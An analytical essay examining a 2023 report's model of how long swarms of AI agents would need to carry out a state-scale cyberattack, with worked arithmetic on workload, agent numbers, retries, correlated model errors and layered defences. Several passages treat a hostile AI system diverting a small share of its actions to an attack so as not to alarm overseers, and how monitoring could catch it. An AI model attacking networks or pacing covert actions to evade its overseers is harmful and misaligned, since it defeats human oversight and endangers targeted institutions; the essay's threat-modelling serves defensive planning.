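# Can many average AI agents stand in for one expert hacker? The substitution as a worst-case assumption

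## The claim and the terms needed to follow it

*Modelling large-scale cyber attacks from advanced AI systems with Advanced Persistent Threats* (2023) argues that several AI agents of ordinary ability can do the work of one expert hacker. It adds that anyone estimating the danger from such agents can ignore the difference in skill, because ignoring it only makes the estimate more cautious. The report was posted on the Effective Altruism Forum and came out of the ERA Fellowship, a summer research programme in Cambridge. Iyngkarran Kumar, who answered a reader's comment beneath the report, apparently wrote it. The report tries to estimate how long an AI system would need to carry out a cyberattack on the scale that states can manage, against a target such as a government department or a power grid.

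The author started from the hours that skilled hackers would need to carry out such an attack, which the report calls the attack workload. The author then worked out the attack calendar time, which is how long a given system would take to complete the attack. This depends on the workload, the number of AI agents, their speed and the share of their actions that they can devote to the attack without alarming their overseers.

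The hours in the estimate are expert hours, but the AI agents have roughly the hacking ability of an ordinary, technically able person. The author addresses this mismatch in a single paragraph, arguing that if there are "no qualitative capability leaps" between a regular person and a skilled hacker, then "X humans with regular hacking capability" can replace one skilled hacker, and an analysis that ignores the distinction describes a worst-case world.

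The X in that phrase is the number of hours a regular-skill agent needs to do what an expert does in one hour. The report gives no value for X and no evidence for working one out.

### Replacing the expert and ignoring the gap

The paragraph contains two separate moves, and readers can easily run them together.

Suppose that five ordinary agents can substitute for one expert. A job that would occupy one expert for a week then occupies five agents for a week, so the total number of hours goes up. The system needs either more time with the same number of agents or more agents to finish in the same time. The substitution therefore makes the attack look harder, and the author writes that its effect on the attack workload "is to increase it".

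The other option is to leave X out of the calculation. The author then counts every hour of an ordinary agent's work as an hour of expert work. The workload stays at its original, lower figure, so the estimated attack time is shorter, and a defender who relies on the estimate prepares for a faster attack than such agents could mount. The estimate is pessimistic only because it omits X, so the paragraph is not a warning that crowds of mediocre agents are more dangerous than experts.

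The two moves also rest on different assumptions. The substitution needs the condition about capability leaps, because no number of ordinary agents can complete an attack if part of it is wholly beyond ordinary ability. The omission doesn't need that condition. If a thousand ordinary agents could never do what one expert does, the attack never succeeds, and any finite estimate of its duration still overstates the danger. The omission instead assumes that an ordinary agent's hour is never worth more than an expert's. This is nearly true by definition for humans of ordinary skill, but for AI systems it is an assumption about their abilities, which the author made by supposing that each agent has a skill profile similar to a human's.

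Expert hours also vary in value. The reader who commented under the report pointed out that human labour varies enormously in quality, and that an organisation can pay for 10,000 "skilled" hours that accomplish very little. Kumar agreed, and guessed that a very strong team might need a small fraction of the hours that a weak one would. Different sources can therefore use "expert" for quite different people, and we can infer little about the exchange rate against the best hackers in the world from the rate against a competent professional.

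### What an attack consists of

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in how someone has set it up, that lets an outsider do something the owner did not intend. An exploit is a working method of taking advantage of that flaw. Finding a vulnerability and building a reliable exploit for it are different tasks, and a person may be able to do only one of them. Many attackers need to do neither, because they use flaws that are already public and tools that other people wrote.

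An advanced persistent threat (APT) is a well-resourced group, usually with links to a state, that runs long intrusions against chosen targets. The 2023 report used these groups as its model of a serious attacker. Its author says their operations usually involve teams of tens to hundreds of skilled people working for months or years.

An intrusion of this kind passes through several stages, which overlap in practice. During reconnaissance, the attackers collect information about the target's staff, suppliers and software. Initial access is when they first get inside the target's network. During lateral movement, they move from machine to machine, gaining wider permissions and looking for anything valuable. They usually steal data at the end, or do damage if that is their purpose.

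The SolarWinds attack, the report's main illustration, went through all of these stages. A group linked to the Russian state tampered with updates to one of SolarWinds's most popular products. Customers downloaded the infected software in the spring of 2020, and nobody discovered the intrusion until December. Four US government departments, including the Treasury and Homeland Security, reported missing emails.

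MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains a public catalogue called ATT&CK that sorts attackers' behaviour into stages like these. Analysts use it to break a large question into smaller ones. For example, in a technical report, researchers at SaferAI and other institutions (2025) based nine models of cyber risk on ATT&CK and used them to estimate how AI changes the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, the chance of success and the resulting harm.

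The stages matter to the substitution because the exchange rate may differ between them. Reconnaissance involves a lot of reading and sorting, which many ordinary agents could probably divide among themselves. Finding a new flaw in well-defended software may be harder to divide up. The report's author thought that most of the work in a large attack comes before the attackers get inside, which might favour a large group of ordinary agents. But the author also expected that attackers of the most valuable targets might have to advance the state of the art, since a sophisticated defender has probably dealt with the known methods. If any part of an attack requires a leap in capability, it is probably this one. A single X for the whole attack averages over these differences, so it is of little use if no number of ordinary agents can complete one of the indispensable steps.

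### AI agents, and how researchers test them

In this field, an AI agent is a language model connected to tools. The model can issue a command to a computer, read the result, choose what to do next and continue until it finishes the task or runs out of resources. The agents in the 2023 report were hypothetical. The author assumed they could plan long-term as well as a human, and acknowledged that no such system existed at the time.

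Reality has since moved closer to that assumption. In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (Schneier on Security, July 2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier wrote that most current AI systems, not only the leading ones, can carry out cyberattacks automatically, though all of them do better when a skilled attacker uses them. He described how the ability to hack has long been separating from skill. In 1998 a hacker needed to understand computers. Later, "script kiddies" with little knowledge ran tools that others had written, and AI has widened the separation.

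Schneier also made a claim similar to the substitution when he wrote that smaller, freely available models, especially groups of them working together, are just as good as the models of the largest AI companies. His essay includes no measurements to support this, and it compares the smaller models with leading AI models rather than with a human expert. Still, it shows that the idea of replacing one strong performer with several weaker ones is not limited to a single forum post.

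This kind of replacement is easier to attempt with software than with people. An operator can start many copies of the same agent and run them in parallel, on separate attempts or on separate parts of one job. The reader who commented under the 2023 report thought this a considerable advantage, because an operator can take on and dismiss agents almost instantly and clone the most productive ones. But copies of one model may be similar enough to fail in the same way. An anonymous reader of Schneier's essay argued that if a defence stops one script kiddie, it stops them all, however many there are. That is true when every attacker runs the same tool, but less clearly true of agents that vary their approach from one attempt to the next.

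Running more copies takes more computing, and so does letting one copy work for longer. Researchers often express the limit on computing as a token budget, which is the number of tokens a model may read and write in one attempt. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of a word. The budget is roughly comparable to a person's working hours, although there is no standard rate for converting one into the other.

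Researchers in this field often use two kinds of test, capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges. A capture-the-flag task (CTF) is a self-contained hacking puzzle in which the contestant proves success by producing a string of characters hidden in a system. CTFs are easy to score and people have played them for decades, so researchers can use them to compare humans with machines. They are also better defined than real attacks, since the contestant knows that a solution exists. A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which researchers can test a whole attack, from first access to final objective. It is more realistic than a CTF because an agent must carry out many steps in sequence and remember what it has learned, but it may have nobody defending it.

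### Loose bounds and false bounds

Knowing the shortest time an attack could take is usually more useful to a defender than knowing exactly how long it would take. If a hostile AI system would need at least a month, weekly inspections of its activity give the defender several chances to catch it. If it needs only three days, the data may be gone before the next inspection. Underestimating the danger can lead to the loss of the network, which is worse than carrying out some unnecessary inspections. An estimate that can err only by overestimating the danger is called a pessimistic bound. The 2023 report claims that its estimate is such a bound because it leaves out the skill gap.

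A bound that holds whatever the exchange rate turns out to be would also spare defenders much of the work of measuring the hacking skill of every new AI system. That work is slow, and the systems change quickly. The security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned in a statement that Schneier quotes that "cyber risk assumptions can become outdated in months, not years". But the warning applies to the bound too, because it rests on an assumption about how good the agents are.

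Bounds can fail in two ways. Suppose a host wants to know how much time there is to cook before a dinner guest arrives from 300 kilometres away. The host assumes empty roads, no stops and a steady 100 kilometres an hour, and concludes that the guest cannot arrive in less than three hours.

If the guest meets traffic and takes four hours, the bound holds and is useful. If the guest visits relatives on the way and arrives two days later, the bound still holds, but it is called loose because it was too far from the actual arrival time to give the host much help in planning. If the guest takes a fast train and arrives after ninety minutes, the bound is false. The generous assumption about traffic didn't prevent this error, which came from assuming that the guest would drive.

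The worst-case assumption counts an hour of a regular-skill agent's work as an hour of an expert's. If the agent needs ten hours, or a thousand, to match one expert hour, the assumption overstates what such agents can do, so the bound is looser but still correct. The bound also holds if these agents cannot do the work at all. However, a defender who treats every AI system as a team of experts cannot tell which systems deserve attention first, and may spend money guarding against the wrong ones.

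The bound would be false only if there were an error in the other direction. AI agents might be better than experts at some long, laborious part of an attack, so that one agent hour is worth several human hours. The original count of expert hours might be too high. Or the attackers might find a route to the target that needs much less work than the historical cases did. Caution about the exchange rate does not reliably cover any of these errors, since it only addresses the possibility that agents are worse than experts.

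The report contains a possible example. Its author considered only AI systems not specially trained for hacking, reasoning that operators would take fewer precautions with them and an attack would be more surprising. The author also called this a worst case. It may be the worst case for surprise, but it is hardly the worst case for speed. In the reply beneath the report, Kumar suggested that a specially trained system might finish an attack in around a tenth of the hours. That figure is a guess, but if it is roughly right, an estimate for untrained systems would be wrong for trained ones.

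Probability theory and research on teamwork can show when many weaker attempts add up to a strong one. Expert judgement can show what practitioners expect, and tests on people can measure how far experts outperform everyone else. Experiments on AI agents can show whether more attempts, more computing or more copies of a cheaper model will close that gap on artificial tasks. Reports of real attacks can show what has worked against actual defenders, at least in the cases that someone discovered and made public.

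## The attack-time model and what the skill gap does to it

Whether an analyst can safely ignore the skill gap depends on where the gap enters the calculation. *Modelling large-scale cyber attacks from advanced AI systems with Advanced Persistent Threats* calculates attack time by dividing the amount of work in the attack by the rate at which the AI system completes it.

### From workload to calendar time

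Suppose that an attack needs W hours of skilled human labour. One agent that works at human speed, and does nothing else, needs W hours to finish. An agent that works V times as fast as a person needs W/V hours, so an agent with a speed of 100 gets through 10,000 hours of human work in 100 hours. If N agents share the work equally, the time falls to W/(N·V). The last quantity, F, is the share of the agents' actions that go towards the attack instead of the work their owner gave them, and it equals 1 if an attacker runs the agents for nothing else. The attack calendar time is then:

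T = W / (N · V · F)

The denominator is the number of hours of human work the system puts into the attack per hour of clock time. If it is 5, the system does as much as five people working around the clock. Very different systems can therefore have the same attack time. In this model, a hundred agents working at five times human speed and spending 1% of their actions on the attack are equivalent to five agents working on it full-time at human speed.

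The model treats all hours of work as interchangeable. It assumes that the agents lose no time coordinating and never wait for one another, although some steps of an intrusion can't begin until others are complete. Both assumptions make the estimate shorter than the real attack would be, so they don't undermine its use as a worst case. The author also acknowledged that the model ignores the agents' tools. This omission is more worrying because it could make the estimate longer than the real attack. An agent with a tool that the human hackers lacked might do a day of their work in a minute.

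### Where the 10,000 hours come from

In its examples, the 2023 report sets W at 10,000 hours. Behind that figure are two estimates, neither of which is a measurement.

One of them starts from the SolarWinds attack. At the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Hearing on the Hack of U.S. Networks by a Foreign Adversary* (2021), Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, said that his company believed at least 1,000 skilled engineers had worked on the operation. The report's author thought that executives whose companies had suffered breaches had a reason to exaggerate, and reduced the number to 200. The operation ran for 14 months, from a test in October 2019 to its discovery in December 2020. The author assumed that the hackers had not all worked throughout, and allowed each of them eight weeks of full-time work:

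200 people × 40 hours × 8 weeks = 64,000 hours

The 200 people and the eight weeks are guesses, which the author says in a footnote were meant only to find the order of magnitude. Other guesses would be just as easy to defend. The total would be 320,000 hours if 1,000 engineers worked for eight weeks, about 480,000 if 200 worked for the full 14 months, and 32,000 if 100 worked for eight weeks.

The other estimate concerns infrastructure. The largest groups run their attacks through servers around the world, and the report attributes about 1,000 of them to a Chinese group known as APT1. The author found no clear indication of how long it takes to assemble such a network, but had an intuition that it takes months or years, and so at least 10,000 skilled hours. (The report's summary gives a wider range, from thousands to tens of thousands.) The estimate may overstate what one attack needs, because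 the servers belonged to a group that could use them for more than one operation. MITRE's definition of this stage, which the report quotes, also includes buying resources as well as stealing them, and attackers who buy servers spend money instead of hours.

The report does not explain how these two figures lead to 10,000. Its summary calls 10,000 hours a lower bound, while its conclusion puts the lower bound at tens of thousands. The smaller number is sensible for a worst case because fewer hours mean a faster attack. It also leaves some room for error, since the SolarWinds estimate would fall below 10,000 hours only if about 30 people, instead of 200, had worked full-time for eight weeks. The report also cites an estimate that ten highly skilled engineers would have needed two to three years to write Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged uranium centrifuges. At 40 hours a week, that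 is roughly 40,000 to 60,000 hours.

Smith's figure of 1,000 engineers is an estimate, and he did not describe any independent count to support it. He told the Senate Intelligence Committee that Microsoft had looked at how much work went into each intrusion and how many intrusions there seemed to have been, then asked its own security engineers how many people they thought were behind them. He added that Microsoft had asked others whether the estimate seemed wrong, and nobody had suggested it was.

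The security blog Errata Security (2021) argued that the real number was probably below 100, mainly because reproducing something takes about ten times the effort of creating it. Microsoft's engineers would have to write software to a specification, whereas hackers can write whatever suits them and build on whatever works. The blogger had spent about six months writing a popular program that, according to code-analysis tools, would cost several million dollars to replicate. This argument rests on analogies and a rule of thumb, so "fewer than 100" is no better measured than "at least 1,000". The technology writer Gruber (2021) also doubted the higher figure, citing Fred Brooks's maxim that adding people to a late software project makes it later. But the maxim fits a single project better than a campaign in which separate teams can work on separate victims.

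For the report's purposes, the number of victims may matter more than the number of engineers. Microsoft was estimating the work behind the whole campaign, but the report treats the total as the work needed to attack one valuable target. By the time of the Senate Intelligence Committee hearing, the US government had identified about 100 affected companies and nine federal agencies. Dividing 64,000 hours by 109 victims gives fewer than 600 hours each, but that is too low, because the attackers had to compromise SolarWinds before they could reach anyone through its software. Kevin Mandia, whose company FireEye discovered the intrusion, described this as a separate first stage that gave the attackers a "menu" of 17,000 companies.

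Reaching one victim by this route therefore takes all the hours of the first stage plus one victim's share of the remaining hours. If the first stage took half of the 64,000 hours, one victim would have taken about 32,000. If it took a tenth, one victim would have taken about 7,000, which is less than the report's minimum. The testimony does not establish how the work was split.

### The report's examples, corrected and extended

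The 2023 report applies the formula to three systems in a table. For 100 agents working at five times human speed and spending 1% of their actions on the attack, the formula gives 10,000/(100 × 5 × 0.01) = 2,000 hours, or about 83 days. The report uses that speed because it might be typical of AI models in a decade.

The first row of the table contains an error. For ten agents at ten times human speed, again with F at 0.01, it lists an attack time of 100 hours, or four days. The formula gives 10,000 hours, or almost 14 months. The printed figure would be right if F were 1, so the author probably left F out of the division. The error makes the system look a hundred times faster than the model implies. Because this overstates the danger, it doesn't undermine the claim to pessimism, but it could mislead a reader about which systems deserve attention.

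None of these figures includes the exchange rate, which multiplies the workload:

T = X · W / (N · V · F)

The table below gives the corrected times, with and without an exchange rate of 10. Its last row comes from the report's discussion of a model that is still in training.

| System | N | V | F | Time printed in the report | Time from the formula (X = 1) | Time with X = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
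| Ten fast agents | 10 | 10 | 0.01 | 100 hours | 10,000 hours (417 days) | 100,000 hours (11 years) |
| A hundred agents | 100 | 5 | 0.01 | 2,000 hours | 2,000 hours (83 days) | 20,000 hours (833 days) |
| "Strong superintelligence" | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 hours | 0.1 hours (6 minutes) | 1 hour |
| Ten agents in training | 10 | 5 | 0.001 | 200,000 hours | 200,000 hours (23 years) | 2,000,000 hours (228 years) |

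In this formula, an agent's speed can offset its lack of skill. An agent that works at five times human speed but needs ten hours of work for each expert hour (X = 10) does half as much as an expert in the same time. At that speed, it would be faster than the expert only if X were below 5.

The report counts an attack as feasible if it takes between 1 and 100 days, and 100 days is 2,400 hours. The system of a hundred agents therefore falls outside the feasible range if X is above 1.2, meaning that its agents need more than 72 minutes of work, at human speed, to do what an expert does in an hour. Even a small skill gap thus decides whether this system counts as a threat, although the author thought it possible to "mostly gloss over" the gap. The workload matters just as much. With the 64,000 hours from the SolarWinds estimate, the same system would need 533 days even if its agents were experts.

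An attacker could make up for a lack of skill with more agents. To finish within 100 days at the same speed and the same F, the system needs 84 agents if X is 1, 834 if X is 10 and 8,334 if X is 100. The number of agents rises in proportion to X, and computing costs probably do too. These figures assume that thousands of agents can divide the work as efficiently as a few dozen, which is unlikely when some steps have to happen in order. Still, the systems in the report range from ten agents to a thousand, so an exchange rate of 10 is well within the differences already considered there.

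Unlike the upper end, the lower end of the feasible range is set by what defenders can respond to. The range excludes attacks lasting minutes or hours because it is difficult to think of measures that would monitor or prevent them, although a six-minute attack is no less feasible for the attacker than a six-week one. If an estimate of attack time is too long, defenders may therefore expect to catch an attack that would be over before they could respond.

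### What has to be true for the bound to hold

For a given system, the estimate is a pessimistic bound if four things are true:

- an hour of an agent's work is worth no more than an hour of an expert's, so X is at least 1;
- the author has not overestimated W;
- the attacker has no cheaper route to the same goal than the one whose hours the author counted; and
- the defender is concerned with the time needed to break into one particular target.

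It isn't necessary for X and W to be right separately. Let W* be the number of expert hours that the cheapest route really needs. The attack then takes X·W*/(N·V·F) hours, while the report's estimate is W/(N·V·F) hours. The estimate is a true bound as long as:

X · W* ≥ W

If the attack really needs 10,000 expert hours, the bound holds for any exchange rate X of 1 or more. If it really needs 2,000, the bound holds only when X is at least 5. An analyst who has overestimated the work this much therefore has a valid bound only until the agents improve enough to push X below 5, and nothing in the estimate would show that it had become false.

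If the agents coordinate poorly, or the target is harder to attack than assumed, the bound is looser but still holds. It becomes false when X·W* falls below W.

SolarWinds provides some evidence about routes that take less work. At the Senate Intelligence Committee hearing, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand cited a Wall Street Journal report that the attackers had reached as many as a third of the victims by means other than SolarWinds. The attackers therefore didn't need the infected update to reach those victims. Nobody at the hearing said how many hours the other routes took, so they may not have taken less work, but a workload estimate based on the SolarWinds route alone is not a safe minimum.

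The condition about a single target matters because much hacking is opportunistic. Errata Security says that hacking a specific target in a specific way is very hard, but hacking any target in any way is easy. People regularly ask the blogger to break into a named person's Facebook account. The blogger would probably fail, but could get into somebody's account within seconds. If an attacker will accept any victim, T is the wrong measure, and the danger depends on how many victims the agents can find and how quickly. Many mediocre agents might do well at that even if they would need centuries to get into one well-defended network. The single-target assumption is more reasonable for the targets the report covers, such as government departments and critical infrastructure, though an attacker might be satisfied with any one of several departments.

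How much an error matters also depends on how the estimate is used. The 2023 report uses it partly to rule out danger. For example, it estimates an attack time of 23 years for a model in training and dismisses such an attack as unrealistic. This reasoning holds if the bound is loose, since the real attack would take even longer, but not if the bound is false and the real attack could be faster. The conclusion about training can withstand a large error, because W would have to fall to 120 hours for the attack to fit into 100 days.

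The report's reassurance about external evaluation, when outside testers examine a model before its release, is weaker. The report allows for up to 100 agents at that stage and suggests attack times of hundreds of days. With the same speed and F as in training, the formula gives 833 days for a workload of 10,000 hours, but only 83 days for 1,000 hours.

The author's monitoring proposals also depend on W. One relies on the fact that a system doing long reconnaissance must repeatedly save and reload what it learns, which gives overseers a chance to notice. The author calculated that this would happen about 200 times over 1,000 hours of work. A system that could do the same reconnaissance in 100 hours would give overseers only 20 chances.

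### If some steps are beyond ordinary agents

The overall X is the average of the exchange rates for the parts of an attack, weighted by the share of expert hours each part takes. Suppose 90% of the work is routine and ordinary agents need two hours for each expert hour of it, while the other 10% is harder and takes them 50 hours for each expert hour. The overall rate is then 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 50 = 6.8, and the hard tenth of the work contributes 5 of that.

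If the condition about capability leaps fails and ordinary agents can never complete one indispensable step, the exchange rate for that step is infinite. The overall rate is then infinite too, even if an expert would spend only 100 of the 10,000 hours on that step. The estimate of 2,000 hours is still a valid bound, but any other finite estimate would be equally valid, so a defender learns nothing from the bound about how dangerous these agents are.

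Testimony to the Senate Intelligence Committee is mixed on whether the SolarWinds attack involved steps of this kind. Mandia called part of what the attackers did inside SolarWinds unique. George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, described another part of the operation as among the most sophisticated, but said the method had been documented since 2017. So at least some of the attackers' skill lay in applying a known method well, which ordinary agents might be able to do slowly.

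Errata Security saw the operation as a steady effort over several years, in which the attackers used one lucky result to move on to the next step. More agents would help with this kind of work because they can try more things. The blogger contrasted it with Stuxnet, which had a very narrow target and a very narrow way to reach it. Extra attempts would help much less in a case like that.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives another reason to doubt that numbers can replace skill. It notes that highly scaled attacks against a given target today "typically all fail or all succeed". Its examples are worms (programs that spread by themselves) and botnets (networks of hijacked computers), both of which repeat much the same action many times. If AI agents behaved this way, even a million ordinary agents would fail at any step that one could not complete. Agents that vary their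 attempts may do better.

An infinite exchange rate also applies only to agents that work without help. An attacker could give the 100 difficult hours to a hired expert or a more capable model and leave the other 9,900 to ordinary agents. If those agents need two hours for each expert hour, the whole attack takes about 19,900 hours of work, and the overall exchange rate is back to about 2. So it would be a mistake to disregard a system only because it cannot complete an attack alone.

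### The figures in the comments

The only numbers the author gave for how skill affects the workload are in the comments under the 2023 report. The reader who raised the subject mentioned "10x engineers", who do ten times as much as an ordinary colleague, as well as engineers who contribute nothing and managers who do enormous damage.

The reader also thought that 10,000 hours was probably on the high side, because offensive hacking doesn't attract the most talented people. It is not a very prestigious career, and government agencies and criminal groups can't match the money and lifestyle these people can find elsewhere. The reader guessed that the most intellectually demanding work happens in universities and leads to research papers. If that is right, past attacks were carried out by people who were good but not outstanding, and a more talented workforce would need fewer hours.

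Kumar replied with rough possible workloads for different teams, but cited no data for them. An exceptional team might have a workload of hundreds to thousands of hours, and a weaker team hundreds of thousands. A capable general-purpose model might match a hacker at the 60th percentile (better than 60% of hackers) and have a workload in the tens of thousands of hours. A model given additional training in hacking might reach the 95th percentile and have a workload in the thousands.

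In a footnote, Kumar called the figure of hundreds of hours rather implausible, saying it would require hundreds of very skilled hackers. This is puzzling, because a larger team shortens the calendar time but not the total hours worked. If 100 people finish a job in one eight-hour day, they have still worked 800 hours. Kumar may have been thinking of calendar time, in which case the lowest figure is not comparable with the others.

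The 10,000 hours also mean something different in the reply. In the report, they are hours of work by skilled hackers, and agents of ordinary skill would need more. In the reply, a model at the 60th percentile needs about that many hours, and a model at the 95th needs about a tenth as many. If the report is right, treating every agent as an expert builds in a safety margin, and the estimate covers even a specially trained system, as long as it is no better than those experts. That margin is small or non-existent if the reply is right, because the estimate already assumes workers only somewhat better than the average hacker.

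With a workload of 1,000 hours, the hundred-agent system would finish in 200 hours, or about eight days, instead of 83 days. With a workload of 300 hours, which is within Kumar's range for an exceptional team, it would finish in two and a half days. A more skilled system is therefore worse than the report's worst case, and a defender who had planned for 83 days would be unprepared for it.

The tenfold difference between the two models is also the closest Kumar came to giving a value for X. It probably understates the exchange rate for a regular-skill agent, because an ordinary technically able person is presumably well below the 60th percentile of hackers.

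The report also uses "worst case" for systems without special training in hacking, because people take fewer precautions with them. In the formula, precautions reduce F, whereas training reduces the number of hours the attack needs. If training cuts the hours to a tenth, the untrained system is more dangerous only if the extra precautions around the trained one cut its F to less than a tenth of the untrained system's. A careful company might achieve that, but an attacker who trained the system on purpose would have no reason to take precautions and could set F to 1. A hundred agents working at five times human speed would then finish a 1,000-hour attack in two hours, which is among the attack times the author left out as too short to defend against.

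## Probability and teamwork: when many weaker attempts equal one strong one

How many average agents it takes to match one expert depends on how skilled the agents are, what happens after a failure, whether the agents all fail for the same reasons, how much of the work they can divide, and whether anyone is watching them.

### Repeated attempts at one task

Suppose that an agent has a probability p of succeeding at a task, and that its attempts are independent, so one failure doesn't make the next any more or less likely. The probability that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, and the probability that at least one succeeds is:

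1 − (1 − p)^k

Researchers who test language models use pass@k to mean the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If an expert succeeds 60% of the time and an agent 1% of the time, the agent needs 92 attempts to match one attempt by the expert. An agent that succeeds 10% of the time needs nine attempts, and one that succeeds 0.1% of the time needs 916.

If each agent gives up after a tenth of the time an expert would spend, 92 attempts take only about 9 times as much total time as one expert attempt. The number of targets also matters. Sixty attempts on sixty different targets produce 0.6 successes on average, the same as one attempt by the expert, but sixty attempts on a single target have only a 45% chance of success because some of the successes are duplicates.

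The formula also assumes that the attacker can recognise a success. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026), which uses the same formula to study how language models can solve more problems on a fixed budget, explicitly assumes a perfect verifier. This is reasonable for much of hacking, since an agent either has access to a machine or doesn't, but less so for reconnaissance. If 92 agents each write a report on the target's weaknesses and only one is right, somebody still has to work out which one it is.

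### Tasks that no number of attempts will solve

Agents with an average success rate of 1% may not succeed equally often on every task. If they succeed 2% of the time on half of the tasks and never on the other half, the average is still 1%, but 92 attempts at each task solve only 42% of the tasks instead of 60%. More attempts can't raise that share above 50%, so no number of these agents can match an expert who solves 60%.

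Most sets of tasks probably lie between these two cases, with some easy tasks, some hard ones and a few that are nearly impossible. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) studied how such a mix affects average success, using data from small language models that had attempted 128 mathematical problems many times. On each problem, the chance that every attempt would fail shrank exponentially as the number of attempts increased, as the formula predicts. The average over all the problems improved much more slowly, following a power law, because the models hardly ever succeeded on a small number of problems. These problems made up more and more of the remaining failures as the models solved the others.

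Repeated attempts help less when an agent's chance of success varies between tasks. If an agent has a 50% chance at every task, ten attempts at each leave about 0.1% of the tasks unsolved. If its chances are instead spread evenly between 0% and 100%, one attempt at each task still solves 50% on average, but k attempts leave 1/(k + 1) of the tasks unsolved. The agent then needs 999 attempts at each task to reach 0.1%.

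*Bank-World* (2026), a test of AI agents on banking work, found an uneven spread of this kind. Three models each made eight attempts at each of 25 tasks. Depending on the model, five to eight tasks never received a full pass, while one model passed six tasks every time. Eight failures don't prove that a task is impossible, because an agent with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would fail eight times in a row 43% of the time.

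A defender will find it difficult to show that an agent can't complete some step of an attack. Even if 100 attempts all fail, the defender can't confidently rule out a success rate of nearly 3%, and at that rate an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes predicting such rare successes from small experiments, but checking the predictions took 10,000 attempts at each problem.

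### Copies with the same blind spots

A thousand copies of a model, with the same instructions and tools, are in effect one agent trying a thousand times. Chance may lead them to try different things, but every copy has the same probability p of succeeding at a given task, and if p is zero, more copies don't help. An attacker can add a different model, which helps if it can do tasks the first model can't. If each model can't do half of the tasks, and their failures are unrelated, only a quarter of the tasks are beyond both, so the largest share the attacker can complete rises from 50% to 75%. It stays at 50% if both models fail at the same half.

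There is some evidence that different models make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions and a job-applicant screening task. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Errors were more alike among models from the same company, and also among more accurate models, even when those came from different companies and had different designs. An attacker who chooses the best models available may therefore get less variety than their names suggest.

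This study measured whether models give the same wrong answer, while an attacker cares about whether they fail at the same task. Its hiring simulation comes closer to measuring that. Each simulated firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If the firms had chosen at random, only 0.3% of applicants would have been rejected by all of twenty firms. When each firm used a randomly selected language model, around 20% were. Part of that 20% reflects real differences in applicants' suitability rather than shared error. But tasks also differ in difficulty, so an attacker who sends twenty models at a hard task faces the same problem.

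Variety within a single model may be even harder to obtain. Wu and others, cited by Kim and colleagues, found that the code a model writes is less varied than the code it learned from, and that changing the instructions or the randomness of the output did not fix this.

Forecasting data can be used to estimate this loss. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasts on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. If every pair of forecasters has a correlation of r, averaging any number of them is worth no more than 1/r independent forecasters. That limit is 1.3 for the models and, at a correlation of 0.2, five for people. Correlated errors matter less in hacking, because an attacker doesn't average the attempts and needs only one to work. These studies give a reason to expect shared blind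 spots in hacking, but none of them tested it, so they don't show how large those blind spots are.

### A ten-step attack

An intrusion is a sequence of steps, and small differences in skill can compound over the sequence. Suppose an attack has ten steps, and an agent succeeds at each step 70% of the time and an expert 95%. The agent would complete all ten without a failure 2.8% of the time (0.7^10), and the expert 60% of the time (0.95^10).

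If every failure means starting over, the agent needs about 21 times as many runs as the expert to succeed, on average. That comparison counts every run as ten steps, even one that fails at the second. If the attacker notices each failure and restarts immediately, the agent needs an average of about 115 steps to complete the attack and the expert about 13, so the agent needs about 8.6 times as many hours. If the attacker can repeat just the failed step, the agent needs about 14 steps and the expert about 11, so the skill gap makes little difference.

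An agent can retry a failed step only if nobody noticed the failure. Suppose defenders notice half of all failures, and being noticed ends the operation. On each attempt at a step, the agent has a 70% chance of succeeding, a 15% chance of failing unnoticed and trying again, and a 15% chance of being caught. It eventually gets through the step 82% of the time (70/85) and through all ten steps 14% of the time, compared with 77% for the expert.

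| What happens after a failed step | Agent | Expert | Agent work per unit of expert work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start over, with the failure discovered only at the end of the run | 35 runs per success | 1.7 runs per success | 21 |
| Start over at once | 115 steps | 13 steps | 8.6 |
| Repeat the step | 14 steps | 11 steps | 1.4 |
| Repeat the step, but half of failures are noticed and end the operation | 14% succeed | 77% succeed | no amount is enough |

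Adding agents doesn't help in the last case, because one agent's mistake ends the operation for all of them, so their chance of success is at most 14 per cent. More agents may even lower it, because if several try the same step at the same time, one can raise the alarm while another is succeeding.

The result changes if the defender removes only the agent that was caught. The others can then continue with separate operations, and ten of these together have about the same chance of success as the expert. So how much extra agents help depends heavily on what a defender does after noticing an attack. A defender who finds one intruder and changes every password is much harder to overwhelm than one who only closes the intruder's account.

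### Layers of defence

An attack with ten steps that must all succeed can also be described as a network with ten defences that must all fail. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026) examines what happens to such a network as the number of attackers grows. The paper is the source of the remark by CSET, where Lohn works, that large-scale attacks on a given target today tend to all fail or all succeed. Lohn considers what would change if AI made each attempt different.

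In the simplest of Lohn's models, each of n defences fails with probability q, independently of the others, and an attempt gets through only if all of them fail. The probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is the repeated-attempt formula with q^n in place of p:

1 − (1 − q^n)^k

If ten defences each fail 43% of the time, the chance that at least one of five attempts gets past all ten is about one in a thousand. Increasing the attempts from five to five million would greatly raise that chance, but the defender could bring it back down with 17 more defences. To keep the same chance of success, an attacker has to multiply the number of attempts each time the defender adds a defence.

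Layers also widen the gap between agents and experts. In the ten-step example, each added step multiplies the number of agent runs needed to match one expert run by 0.95/0.7, or about 1.36. With twenty steps, it takes about 450 agent runs instead of 21. A defender can therefore raise this number by adding layers, without knowing anything about the agents.

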